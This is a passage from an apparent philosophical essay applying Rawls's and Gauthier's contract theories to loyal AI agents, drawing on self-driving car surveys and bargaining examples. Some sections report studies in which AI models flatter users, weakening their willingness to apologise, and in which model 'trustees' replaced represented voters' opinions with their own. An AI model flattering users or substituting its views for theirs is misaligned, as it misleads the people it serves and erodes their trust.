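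Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with human participants, but related experiments bear on the results. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) compared how people divided wealth in a group without knowing their own place in it with how they chose investments that carried the same risks for themselves. Any difference must come from concern for the group. People fell into distinct types, and their type was unexpectedly independent of their attitude to risk. This supports the claim that choices behind a veil are about more than risk.

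The veil may not bring those types together. UniDistance Suisse's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil. This made them less selfish but pushed them further apart, because each moved towards their own ideal of fairness. In other veil experiments, on driving, participants have favoured saving the greater number. A veil can remove self-interest and still leave people divided between Harsanyi's view and Rawls's.

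When people can choose a compromise between raising the average income and raising the lowest income, they often do. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on how to distribute income before learning which income class they would be in. In 23 groups, they chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. One group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, one chose the highest average with no conditions, two chose the highest average with a cap on inequality, and seven didn't agree.

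With the payoffs in the table, this compromise leads to bounded loyalty if the guaranteed minimum is between 2 and 4, even when unrestricted loyalty gives well-placed people 14. If the minimum is 5, only impartial agents meet it. The students' answer resembles a rule that lets people get ahead once everyone is safe from the worst outcomes, though the students were dividing income, not choosing rules for software.

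Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents in place of students. Of 33 groups, 29 chose the average with a minimum, so the agents agreed more than the students had. The results varied with the model and the language. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the agents' character descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. Deck and colleagues warn against treating such agents as substitutes for people. If a company used its own agents to settle which rule people would accept behind a veil, its choice of model would partly decide the answer.

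## What have self-driving cars that favour their passengers taught about these tests?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students, and the AI agents that took their place, did not have to buy anything after choosing a rule, but buyers of self-driving cars may have to. A car that protects its occupant even when that harms other people is a loyal machine, and researchers have surveyed people's views of such cars and applied contract theories to the cars.

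Suppose a car is carrying Dana when four pedestrians step into the road, too close for it to stop. Braking in its lane will probably kill all four, while swerving into a wall will probably kill Dana. The car's maker could program it to protect the passenger, which is roughly unrestricted loyalty, or to minimise deaths whoever is inside, which is close to the rule impartial agents would follow. The maker could also use a rule that people would have agreed to before they knew whether they would be in the car or in the road.

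### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In one survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for this kind of car and 50 for one that protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points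 for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have, and 33 as a car to buy.

A law could close this gap by making every car minimise deaths, but most participants opposed one. Their median rating of how likely they were to buy a car was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying cars that would avoid many ordinary crashes. The purchases were hypothetical, and participants earned 25 cents for taking part. Bonnefon and colleagues also say that these opinions may not last, because the public debate had only just begun.

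Later studies suggest that the gap depends partly on how researchers describe the crash. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that Bonnefon's participants always imagined being the passenger, although people who buy cars are pedestrians too. In their first experiment, 300 people rated the two kinds of car and divided £50,000 between them. Some read that they were the passenger, and others read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Among people who considered both roles, the mismatch between moral judgement and spending disappeared.

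*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes a similar finding by Frank and colleagues. People who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's, but most still preferred to sacrifice the passenger. This is hard to reconcile with the 23 per cent in Bonnefon's survey, so no single figure for how selfish passengers are is very reliable.

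### What the veil does to judgements about crashes

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested whether reasoning behind a veil changes later moral judgements. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, participants first said what they would want, out of pure self-interest, if they had an equal chance of being anyone in a dilemma. They then judged an ordinary version of the dilemma, without the veil. In the first stage of the car case, they imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if the law made it stay on course.

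People who had been through the first stage later made more utilitarian choices, both when considering policy for self-driving cars and when choosing whether to give real money to a more or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues found that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking other people's perspectives could explain the effect.

Martin and colleagues object that the odds in the first stage are uneven, so a selfish person has an obviously safer option. In their own version, people have an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. A selfish person then faces the same risk of death however the car is programmed, so anyone who still wants it to swerve cares how many people die. This version isolates concern for others better, but it is a less accurate model of the veil of ignorance, because ten of the eleven people in the crash are pedestrians and someone who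 doesn't know which of them they are should expect to be a pedestrian.

The veil pushed Huang's participants towards saving the most people and Weidinger's towards helping the worst off. The two results are compatible. In the crash, somebody dies whatever the car does, so someone who cares only about the worst outcome has no reason to prefer either option until they count how many people suffer it. The harvesting game had a worst-placed player to help. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno et al. (2023) used one veil modelled on Rawls and one on Harsanyi in car dilemmas. They found that veil reasoning affected people's judgements, but its influence seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information.

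### A car that applies maximin

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed that cars should apply maximin to people's chances of survival. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, works through his method with a case like Dana's. The last row of the table shows the expected number of survivors, which is the sum of the chances.

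| | Car brakes in its lane | Car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of survival | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Each of four pedestrians' chance | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Lowest chance | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected survivors | 1.19 | 3.97 |

The algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival under each action and picks the action where that chance is higher. Here it is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so the car brakes and probably kills four people. If the two figures were swapped, the car would swerve. A car that minimised deaths would swerve in both cases.

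If the lowest chances of survival are equal, the algorithm removes them and compares the next-lowest. If it finds no difference, it picks at random. The result can depend on how it removes them. Suppose a car will hit four people unless it swerves and hits one, and that anyone hit has a 0.01 chance of survival and anyone missed has a 0.99 chance. If the algorithm removes every 0.01 at once, only figures of 0.99 remain on both sides, and the car chooses at random between one likely death and four. If it removes one person from each side at a time, it next compares 0.01 for staying on course with 0.99 for swerving, so the car swerves. The second method is the usual way to extend maximin, and the philosopher Geoff Keeling points out that it saves the greater number in such cases.

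Keeling rejects Leben's answer, partly because the algorithm compares probabilities of survival. Survival is a primary good, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is one. A tenant who gets 5 units instead of 1 is better off for as long as the arrangement lasts, but a pedestrian whose chance of survival is 0.05 instead of 0.01 will most likely die either way.

Keeling also appeals to a standard assumption about rational choice, the Archimedean property. It implies that if you would rather drive to the coast than stay at home, and rather stay at home than die, you would still choose the drive if the risk of death were small enough. Someone who always picks the option with the least bad worst outcome violates this assumption, because they would stay at home however small the risk.

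The algorithm is similarly one-sided. In the table, it lowers four people's chances of survival by 0.94 each to raise the lowest chance by 0.04. Someone equally likely to be any of the five would have a 79 per cent chance of surviving if the car swerved and a 24 per cent chance if it braked.

Leben anticipated the complaint that his car kills too many people, and replied that a chooser behind a thick enough veil might still prefer maximin, and that any rule people follow consistently will sometimes give strange results. The first reply is weak because Rawls recommended maximin partly for choosers who can't assign probabilities, and Leben's algorithm requires them. The second is true, but it is an equally good defence of a car that minimises deaths. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben gives maximin a different foundation, as the best solution to the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures.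 Others have started from self-interest and reached a rule that minimises deaths.

### One setting for selfish buyers

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the law should impose a single setting on all cars, and that even selfish buyers have reason to want it. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, presents their example of three people in two cars. Suppose that two of them ride together, that each is equally likely to be the one alone, and that only one car's occupants can survive. If each car protects its own and chance decides the outcome, the expected number of deaths is

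$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1.5.$$

If the law makes both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. Each person's risk in such a crash falls from a half to a third.

Buyers won't all choose the setting that minimises harm by themselves. Gogoll and Müller imagine a driver, Johanna, who believes everyone else has chosen it. She still has a strong reason to set her own car to put her life first. Everyone else has the same reason, so they are all in the prisoner's dilemma that Dana and Omar faced when they bought agents.

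The argument depends on each person being equally likely to be the one alone. Suppose Johanna always drives to work by herself. The law always favours a car with two people in it over hers, so in such a crash her risk rises from a half to 1, while theirs falls from a half to zero. She has no selfish reason to agree to the law. Scanlon's test doesn't clearly favour her either, since her loss is as large as the gain to each of the other two. A contractualist who supports the law has to rely on the disputed idea that the second person breaks the tie.

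*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against letting owners choose an ethics setting and against imposing one, and concludes that cars should have no ethics settings.

### Sharing out smaller risks

Cars rarely have to choose who dies, but they share out small risks on every journey. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches. If it passes close to her, her risk of death is 4 in a billion and the passenger's is 1 in a billion. If it moves over towards the lorry, both risks are 3 in a billion.

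*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that we should judge such policies by the risks at the time of the decision, the ex ante view discussed earlier. If a friend advises you to fly from Egypt to South Africa because it is safer than going by boat, the advice is good even if the plane crashes. By this reasoning, someone who cycles as often as she rides in such cars should want the car to pass close, because her average risk is then 2.5 in a billion instead of 3. But a cyclist who never uses these cars is in Ruth's position, since her risk rises from 3 to 4 and she gains nothing. A fair rule would therefore limit each person's share of the risk as well as the total.

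People may accept such limits more readily than a car that would kill them. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* found that people in Germany who imagined being passengers accepted a higher chance of a collision for themselves if it made a more severe collision less likely for others. In *Autonomous driving*, the Technical University of Munich says its software spreads risk between pedestrians and motorists and is probably the first to incorporate the 20 ethics recommendations of a European Commission expert group.

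Lawmakers have been cautious. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 forbids cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age. This rules out a refinement Leben considered, in which the algorithm would take into account how many healthy years each person had left. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with leading the world in regulating these cars, but describes the Act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

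### From cars to agents that bargain

The gap between what people endorse and what they buy probably carries over to agents. Dana may sincerely want Omar's agent to respect other applicants and still choose one for herself that doesn't. A company that sold only considerate agents would then lose customers, so protections for third parties would have to apply to every agent.

Bonnefon's warning also applies to AI agents. If people dislike regulated agents, some will do without, and the patient with the disputed hospital bill may lose her advocate. Others will find an unregulated agent, which is easier than importing a car. These surveys didn't ask about agents, so the size of the gap is unknown. The experiment by Martin and colleagues suggests asking people to imagine receiving an agent's messages as well as sending them.

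Contract theorists who study cars have also had to decide who applies the test. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car that weighs the claims of the road users around it, and finds that Scanlon's theory fits such a car only partly. Contractualists test principles, and here the car's designers have to do the testing. It would also suit loyal agents to have designers test the rules and agents follow them. Dana's agent could follow a rule about viewing slots without working out, for each flat, who could reasonably reject it.

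A passenger gives up very little by accepting a rule that minimises deaths, because she will probably never be in a deadly crash. But Dana's agent has a conflict of interest with somebody in almost every negotiation, so she would give up something each time if the agent were limited.

Another objection to Leben's algorithm is that it protects whoever is most likely to die, so people could gain by taking fewer precautions. He replied that such crashes are too rare for this gain to outweigh the ordinary benefits of being careful. Agents that always gave way to the worst-placed applicant would create the same incentive every day, because each applicant's agent would have reason to present its principal as desperate.

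Counting harms also helps less in a rent negotiation than in a crash. A car can compare how many people might die on each side, but haggling over rent only moves money between Dana and Mrs Pell, so a rule that minimises total harm favours neither of them unless the money matters more to one.

Most passengers are pedestrians later the same day, so they might all gain from a common rule. Applicants for flats are similar, because Dana and Omar could easily change places. But a letting company never has to look for somewhere to live, so it has no selfish reason to accept limits on its own agents in exchange for protection as a tenant.

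## Could the rules for loyal agents be public, stable and compatible with self-respect?

A letting company with nothing to gain from limits on its agents will keep to them only if it has some other reason to. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls thought people behind the veil would take such problems into account, because they will have to live under the principles they choose. They look ahead to life under each principle in three ways. Publicity (section 23) means that everyone knows the principles and knows that others accept them. Stability (sections 69 to 76) means that people who live under the principles come to want to do their part, strongly enough to resist the temptation to cheat. The social bases of self-respect (sections 29, 67 and 82) are the features of a society that help people feel that their plans are worth carrying out.

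Like the choice behind the veil, these conditions apply to agents only if agents have become part of society's basic structure.

### Which rules still work when everyone knows them?

Everyone might follow a principle without realising that others do too. Publicity also requires the people behind the veil to consider what happens once everyone knows that the principle is generally followed. In section 69, Rawls excludes principles that would work well only if few people knew they were in force. He also excludes Plato's Noble Lie, a myth meant to make citizens content with their rank.

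Publicity counts against some tactics that unrestricted loyalty allows. Suppose one applicant in a hundred will soon be homeless and says so. If nobody else makes this claim, Mrs Pell can believe it. But if the law doesn't forbid false claims, and the agents of one in ten other applicants make one, then 1,000 applicants will produce 10 true claims and 99 false ones, so only about 9 per cent will be true. Once Mrs Pell knows that the rule permits this, she has reason to ignore all such claims, including Omar's.

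Bluffing might still work now and then, as it does in poker, where everyone knows that players bluff. So publicity doesn't make unrestricted loyalty unworkable, but its defenders have to count the lost trust as one of its drawbacks. Keeping a secret, unlike bluffing, works just as well when everyone knows that agents do it. An agent can still hide the highest rent Dana would pay, and Mrs Pell can still hide her own limit. Making the rules public doesn't require anyone to reveal their finances.

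A rule requiring agents to be impartial has its own difficulty, because it would depend on information that its users had reason to falsify. If Dana knows that her agent will give Omar's needs the same weight as hers, she has reason to tell it that her lease ends sooner than it does. A promise of confidentiality wouldn't help, because the agent could act on what she said without repeating it.

### Hidden limits and hidden loyalties

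Suppose a company builds its agents to give way to applicants who are about to become homeless, but doesn't tell its customers because it fears they would leave. Dana's agent withdraws, and she hears only that the flat has gone. She might have accepted the limit if she had known about it, but she would resent learning that the company had hidden it. The limit may be justified, but the company's policy fails the test of publicity because it depends on her ignorance.

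A utilitarian might reply that the secret makes people better off on average. Rawls answers a similar argument in section 29. He says that anyone who thinks average welfare is the right standard for a society has to defend it as the one everyone publicly accepts. They can't raise the average by encouraging people to believe in a different standard.

The company could announce the limit without publishing every detail of how it checks claims. If it listed the exact evidence of homelessness that its agents accept, other agents might learn to fake it. Similarly, taxpayers know the tax rules and that inspectors check some returns, but not which ones.

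An agent can also depart from its user's wishes without anyone planning it. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways a language model could vote on someone's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how each result would affect the person over time, in one version by scoring six five-year periods, and chose the better result. Four models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans.

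On 15 contested policies, the trustees' votes moved towards the opinions the models gave when they weren't representing anyone. As a trustee giving most weight to the long term, GPT-4o voted in line with its own default opinion 83 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent as a delegate. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Votes cast on behalf of Republican and lower-income voters shifted most. The method has some value, because it brought votes closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree.

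The study used simulated voters and older models, but it shows how an agent meant to serve Dana's real interests could replace her opinions with its own. She would have good reason to resent this if the agent were writing to her member of parliament. Publicity therefore requires makers to look for such drift as well as to be open about the limits they chose. A later section discusses exactly what they should have to disclose.

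Hidden loyalty to the provider is harder to defend than a hidden limit. A company that made Dana's agent give way to a homeless applicant could at least explain to her whom it was protecting. If the company took a letting firm's money to favour that firm's flats, only the firm and the company would benefit. Once users knew, they would trust the agent's list of flats less, and the firm would get less for its money. Some people might accept an openly sponsored agent because it was free. But if only poorer people used sponsored agents, everyone would know that poorer people had agents with divided loyalties.

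### The temptation to get an unbounded agent

Even if everyone knows and supports the rule of bounded loyalty, each person could gain by secretly breaking it. Suppose Dana and five other people want the same flat, and the letting company picks one request at random. The rule allows each applicant one request, but an unbounded agent sends two. The table shows Dana's chance of getting the flat.

| | The other five send one request each | The other five send two requests each |
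|---|---|---|
| **Dana's agent sends one** | 1 in 6 (17%) | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| **Dana's agent sends two** | 2 in 7 (29%) | 2 in 12 (17%) |

Dana always does better by sending two requests, but if everyone sends two, each person's chance returns to 17 per cent. Both causes of instability that Rawls identifies in section 76 appear here. Dana is tempted to take advantage of people who keep the rule, because this would raise her chance to 29 per cent. She also fears that others will break it, which would cut her chance to 9 per cent if she kept it.

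Rawls relies on people's sense of justice to overcome both. He thinks children come to love parents who clearly love them, and later learn to trust associates who clearly do their share. When people see that just institutions benefit them and those they care about, they come to want to support those institutions. They would then feel guilty about cheating, and because everyone knows this about everyone else, nobody has to cheat to protect themselves from other people's cheating.

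In section 86, he adds that a person who only pretended to be fair would have to keep up a pose and would lose her spontaneity. She also couldn't choose whom her cheating hurt, so some of the victims would be her friends. Loyal agents could reduce both problems. Dana's agent could keep up the pose for her. Before sending a second request, it could also check that none of her friends had applied, if it had her contacts.

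People are also more likely to break a rule that demands too much of them. Rawls calls this problem the strains of commitment, and in section 29 he argues that people can't agree to a principle in good faith if it might lead to a result they couldn't accept. A rule requiring agents to be impartial could put this strain on a parent whose agent gives up her child's place at a clinic because another child is somewhat sicker. She would probably look for a different agent. Unrestricted loyalty would put the strain on Ruth, who would have to accept being shut out of flats so that other people's agents could pursue their users' interests without limit.

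Bounded loyalty seems to demand less of both women, as long as its protections don't require enormous sacrifices. This counts against Ashford's more demanding view of what people owe one another. It also supports bounded loyalty when maximin ranks it equal with impartial agents. Rawls says people behind the veil would choose the more stable principles if other things were equal, though he doesn't treat stability as decisive.

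### Can software remove the problem?

If every agent were built so that it couldn't send a second request, Dana couldn't act on her temptation and would have no reason to fear anyone else's. In section 76, Rawls describes the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory as a mechanism that stabilises cooperation. People keep the rules because they believe the sovereign can enforce them. Limits built into agents could also stabilise cooperation, mostly without police or punishments.

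But Rawls wanted stability to come from citizens supporting just rules out of their own sense of justice. In section 69, he contrasts this with a society whose lawmakers arrange incentives so that selfish people promote the general good. Those people comply only as a means to their own ends. With built-in limits, Dana wouldn't even have to decide whether to comply.

This matters in practice because built-in limits can't cover every agent. Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own computer may not need to accept a company's limits. The rule therefore depends on most people not wanting to escape it. It also depends on voters keeping it in force, and people who know a limit only from their agent's refusals may vote to remove it.

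Built-in limits may also produce less trust than voluntary restraint. Rawls argues in section 71 that people come to trust others who do their part "with evident intention". If Dana's agent gives way to Omar because it can't do anything else, Omar learns nothing about Dana's intentions.

A defender of built-in limits can reply that most people need some assurance before they act on good motives. Dana may be happy to send one request if everyone else does, but may send two if she expects to be cheated. Built-in limits remove that fear, so she can act on the sense of justice she already has. Rawls accepts in section 86 that compliance would be imperfect if it were completely voluntary, and asks when people behind the veil would agree to penalties.

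So enforcement and a sense of justice can work together, but the agent's design affects whether they do. An agent could tell Dana that it had withdrawn because another applicant had nowhere to live. It could also let her give way when the rule didn't require it, and tell Omar that she had chosen to. Dana would then understand the limit, and Omar would have some evidence of her goodwill. There seems to be little direct evidence on how people's sense of justice develops when software does most of the rule-following for them.

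Rawls thought a conception of justice needed only to be stable enough. He later became more cautious about the outlook citizens would have to share, and presented his theory as a form of political liberalism instead of as part of a comprehensive liberal view of life. On that version, people could support the limits on agents for different religious or philosophical reasons.

### Agreeable assistants and the willingness to apologise

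If rules for agents depend on people's sense of justice, it matters whether AI assistants weaken it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and approve of what they do. The researchers first tested 11 models, partly on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

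They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an agreeable or a critical model in an eight-round live chat. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

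People who had chatted with the agreeable model felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point, or 10 per cent, less willing to make amends. The drops in willingness were larger in the imagined disputes, at 28 and 21 per cent. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received critical ones.

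These results bear on Rawls's account of stability. He says in section 71 that people who feel guilty want to repair the harm, are willing to admit the wrong, and apologize, which is close to what the experiments measured. He also thinks people learn to be fair by learning to see things from other people's positions. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

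Knowing more about the assistant may not protect people. In one study, participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Participants also rated agreeable replies as better and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the source. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to make their assistants flattering.

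The study has important limits. Its participants were English speakers in the United States. It relied mainly on the forum's users to judge who was in the wrong, although other judges gave similar results. No group received a neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The experiments measured intentions after one exchange, and those intentions may not last or lead to action. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

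The assistants in the study gave advice and didn't act for anyone. A loyal agent also doesn't have to flatter its user, and its duty to keep her informed can include telling her that she has treated someone badly. But under unrestricted loyalty, an agent drafting Dana's complaint to Mrs Pell would have no reason to raise Mrs Pell's side of the story unless this helped Dana.

### An advocate or a mark of rank

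Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important primary good. In section 67, he divides it into a person's conviction that her plans are worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry them out, as far as this is in her power. He thinks people would want to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect "at almost any cost".

For someone who never had an advocate, an agent could strengthen both. Ines could go to her eviction hearing knowing that she had a defence and how to present it. If the state gave every tenant an agent for such hearings, it would also be telling her that her case deserved to be heard. Flattery wouldn't do this, though it might make her feel better for a while. In section 82 Rawls rejects using false beliefs to control envy and similar feelings, and the same reasoning seems to apply to an assistant that told Ines she was right about everything.

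Agents could also damage self-respect by showing everyone a person's rank. Suppose each message names the model that wrote it, so companies can answer the most expensive models first. Someone with a cheap agent would be marked as less important before anyone read her application. Rawls warns in section 82 that when status depends on relative position, nobody can rise unless somebody else falls. He would base self-respect on equal basic liberties instead, because everyone can have these at once.

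Rawls thinks people can live with differences in income much more easily than with inferior standing as citizens. By this reasoning, having a weaker agent for buying snowboards would be no worse than having an older car. Having a weaker agent in court or for writing to the council would be much more serious, because it would lower the user's standing as a citizen. This strengthens the case for public agents, which would have to be equally good for these civic purposes even if people could buy better ones for shopping.

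The volunteers in Anthropic's market who had the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair, but they didn't know that their agents were weaker, so their ratings don't show that unequal agents do little harm to self-respect. Publicity requires us to judge the arrangement as people would see it if they knew. Rawls makes the same point about utilitarianism in section 29, arguing that if its public recognition made people lose self-esteem, there would be "no way around this drawback". Where the damage is severe, he would let us count it when comparing how well the worst-off do. The badly placed might then get less than 4 under bounded loyalty in the earlier table, unless good public agents prevented the damage.

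### Dealing with people only through machines

Even equally good agents might weaken self-respect if people rarely dealt with one another directly. In section 29, Rawls describes a duty of mutual respect, which requires people to be civil to one another and willing to explain their actions, especially when they overrule someone's claims. Suppose Mrs Pell's agent rejects Omar's application and sends the reasons to his agent. Omar may get a fuller explanation than a busy landlord would have written, but Mrs Pell may not even know that he applied, so he has no sign that she was willing to explain the decision to him.

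This may not matter much in ordinary business. Many people already deal with banks and insurers through forms, and few would miss talking to them by phone. Rawls thinks people can normally maintain their self-respect if they belong to at least one community that shares their interests and values what they do. Omar could let his agent deal with every landlord in town and still get that support from his choir.

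The risk is greater if people use agents for disputes with friends, neighbours and colleagues. If Dana's agent writes an apology and her neighbour's agent accepts it, the dispute may be formally settled, but the neighbour still doesn't know whether Dana is sorry. An agent could instead tell Dana how her neighbour sees the matter and leave the apology to her.

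## Would self-interested bargainers agree to send loyal agents?

Rawls hoped that people living under fair rules would come to care about fairness. Gauthier's theory, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), doesn't depend on this. If he is right that self-interest alone gives people reason to accept shared limits, then limits on loyal agents could work even among people who don't care about Ruth.

*Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, explains that he calls a perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone". People who pursue their own interests there make nobody worse off, so they need no moral limits, and unrestricted loyalty would be harmless. The market for flats is different, because Dana's agent can fill the viewing slots or mislead Mrs Pell. For situations like this, Gauthier offers a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, a limit on the position from which people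 start bargaining, and an argument that it is rational to keep the agreement.

### Splitting the gain from a flat

As before, Mrs Pell would accept as little as £900 a month and Dana would pay up to £1,000. Suppose a rent of £900 is worth 10 to Dana and 0 to Mrs Pell, a rent of £1,000 is worth 0 to Dana and 4 to Mrs Pell, and both values change steadily in between. With Dana's payoff first, the possible deals lie on a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 4). Without a deal, both get 0, which is their no-agreement point.

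Each starts by claiming as much as the other could accept, so Dana claims 10 and Mrs Pell claims 4. They can't both have what they claim, and Gauthier measures how much each gives up as a share of what she could have gained:

$$\text{relative concession} = \frac{\text{best claim} - \text{outcome}}{\text{best claim} - \text{no-agreement payoff}}.$$

At a rent of £950 the payoffs are (5, 2). Dana's concession is (10 − 5)/10 and Mrs Pell's is (4 − 2)/4, so both concede half. At any other rent, one of them concedes more than half. Gauthier's principle, minimax relative concession, selects the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. He argues that equally rational people won't make larger concessions than they could expect of each other.

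Because each concession is a fraction, nobody has to compare Dana's 5 with Mrs Pell's 2. But this also means the principle takes no account of need. A landlord who lives on the rent from one flat gets the same terms as a company with four thousand flats if their payoffs fall along the same line.

### When a better agent changes the starting point

Suppose Dana's agent searches more widely and finds another flat worth 4 to her. She will refuse any rent above £960, so Mrs Pell can claim at most 2.4. Equal concessions now give a rent of £930 and payoffs of (7, 1.2). Dana concedes (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) and Mrs Pell concedes (2.4 − 1.2)/2.4, both a half. Dana saves £20 a month only because her agent found her an alternative.

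Gauthier restricts what people may bring to the bargain. His Lockean proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids making others worse off unless this is necessary to avoid making oneself worse off. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that the baseline is what the other person could expect in one's absence, and that failing to make someone better off doesn't count as making her worse off. The proviso allows the shift to £930 because Mrs Pell still has 0 without a deal, as she would if Dana had never applied.

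It would rule out some profitable tactics. Suppose Mrs Pell has another applicant who offers £960. Without a deal with Dana she would have 2.4, so equal concessions give a rent of £980. Dana's agent instead promises £1,000, waits until Mrs Pell has turned the other applicant away, and then withdraws the promise and haggles the rent down to £950. Mrs Pell would have had £960 if Dana had never applied, so the agent has worsened her situation, and Gauthier would calculate the fair rent as if the other offer were still open.

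The proviso is less helpful between rivals. Dana's application makes Omar worse off, because he might have got the flat if she hadn't applied. But she might have got it if he hadn't applied, so she would lose by giving way to him. The exception seems to let both of them compete. It may even let Dana's agent take all six viewing slots, since each rival who sees the flat reduces her chance of getting it. Ruth therefore can't rely on the proviso to get her a viewing.

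### Other ways to divide the gain

John Nash's earlier solution is the outcome with the largest product of the bargainers' gains. At £950 the product is 5 × 2 = 10, while at £940 it is 6 × 1.6 = 9.6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most she could gain. With two bargainers this amounts to Gauthier's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* calls the maximin proportionate gain solution.

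All three give the same rent when the possible deals form a straight line, but they can differ when the law rules some deals out. If the law caps the rent at £950, Nash's solution is still £950, because the cap removes only deals that his solution wouldn't have selected. Gauthier's solution changes, because Mrs Pell can now claim a payoff of at most 2. Dana and Mrs Pell each concede a third of their maximum payoff, which leaves Dana with about 6.67 and Mrs Pell with about 1.33, at a rent of about £933. If two agents settled rents by formula, whoever chose the formula would decide who got the £17 a month difference.

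An egalitarian solution would instead give each woman a gain of about 2.86, at a rent of about £971. To use it, we would have to know that a unit of gain means the same to Dana as to Mrs Pell.

### Bargaining over the four rules

People can bargain over a rule for agents in the same way. The table uses the invented payoffs from the veil-of-ignorance discussion, but here everyone knows whether they are well placed, middling or badly placed. It shows how much each group gains or loses under each rule, relative to each of two starting points.

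| Rule | Well placed / middling / badly placed, starting from no agents | Well placed / middling / badly placed, starting from unrestricted loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted loyalty | +4 / +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Bounded loyalty | **+1 / +2 / +2** | −3 / +1 / +3 |
| Impartial agents | −1 / +2 / +3 | −5 / +1 / +4 |
| No agents | 0 / 0 / 0 | −4 / −1 / +1 |

If people start without agents, bounded loyalty is the only rule that makes everyone better off. The badly placed would refuse unrestricted loyalty, and the well placed would refuse impartial agents. But if people already have unrestricted agents, the well placed lose under every alternative, so they have no reason to agree to one. If people could transfer payoffs like money, the other two groups could pay the well placed 3 to accept bounded loyalty and still have 1 left to share. The people harmed by the agents would be paying the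 agents' users to restrict them.

The result therefore depends on the starting point. The proviso gives Gauthier some reason to start the bargaining without agents, because unrestricted loyalty makes badly placed people worse off than before. But some of that loss comes from ordinary competition, which the proviso seems to allow. A letting company with excellent agents would ask why it should give up its advantage before bargaining begins. *Morals by Convention* reports the criticism that Gauthier builds moral principles into a starting point he presents as purely rational, and the company's question shows why this criticism is strong.

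Gauthier answers that people have no reason to keep an agreement voluntarily if others forced them into a weak position beforehand. Tenants who accepted bad terms only under pressure would break them as soon as they safely could. So the company has a selfish reason to respect the proviso if it needs their willing cooperation, but not if it can make them comply.

### Why keep the agreement?

Suppose Dana, Omar and the other applicants agree that each agent will request one viewing. As in the earlier contest for one flat, Dana would still gain if her agent secretly requested two. Hobbes proposed a sovereign to enforce such agreements, whereas Gauthier thinks reason can be enough to make people keep them.

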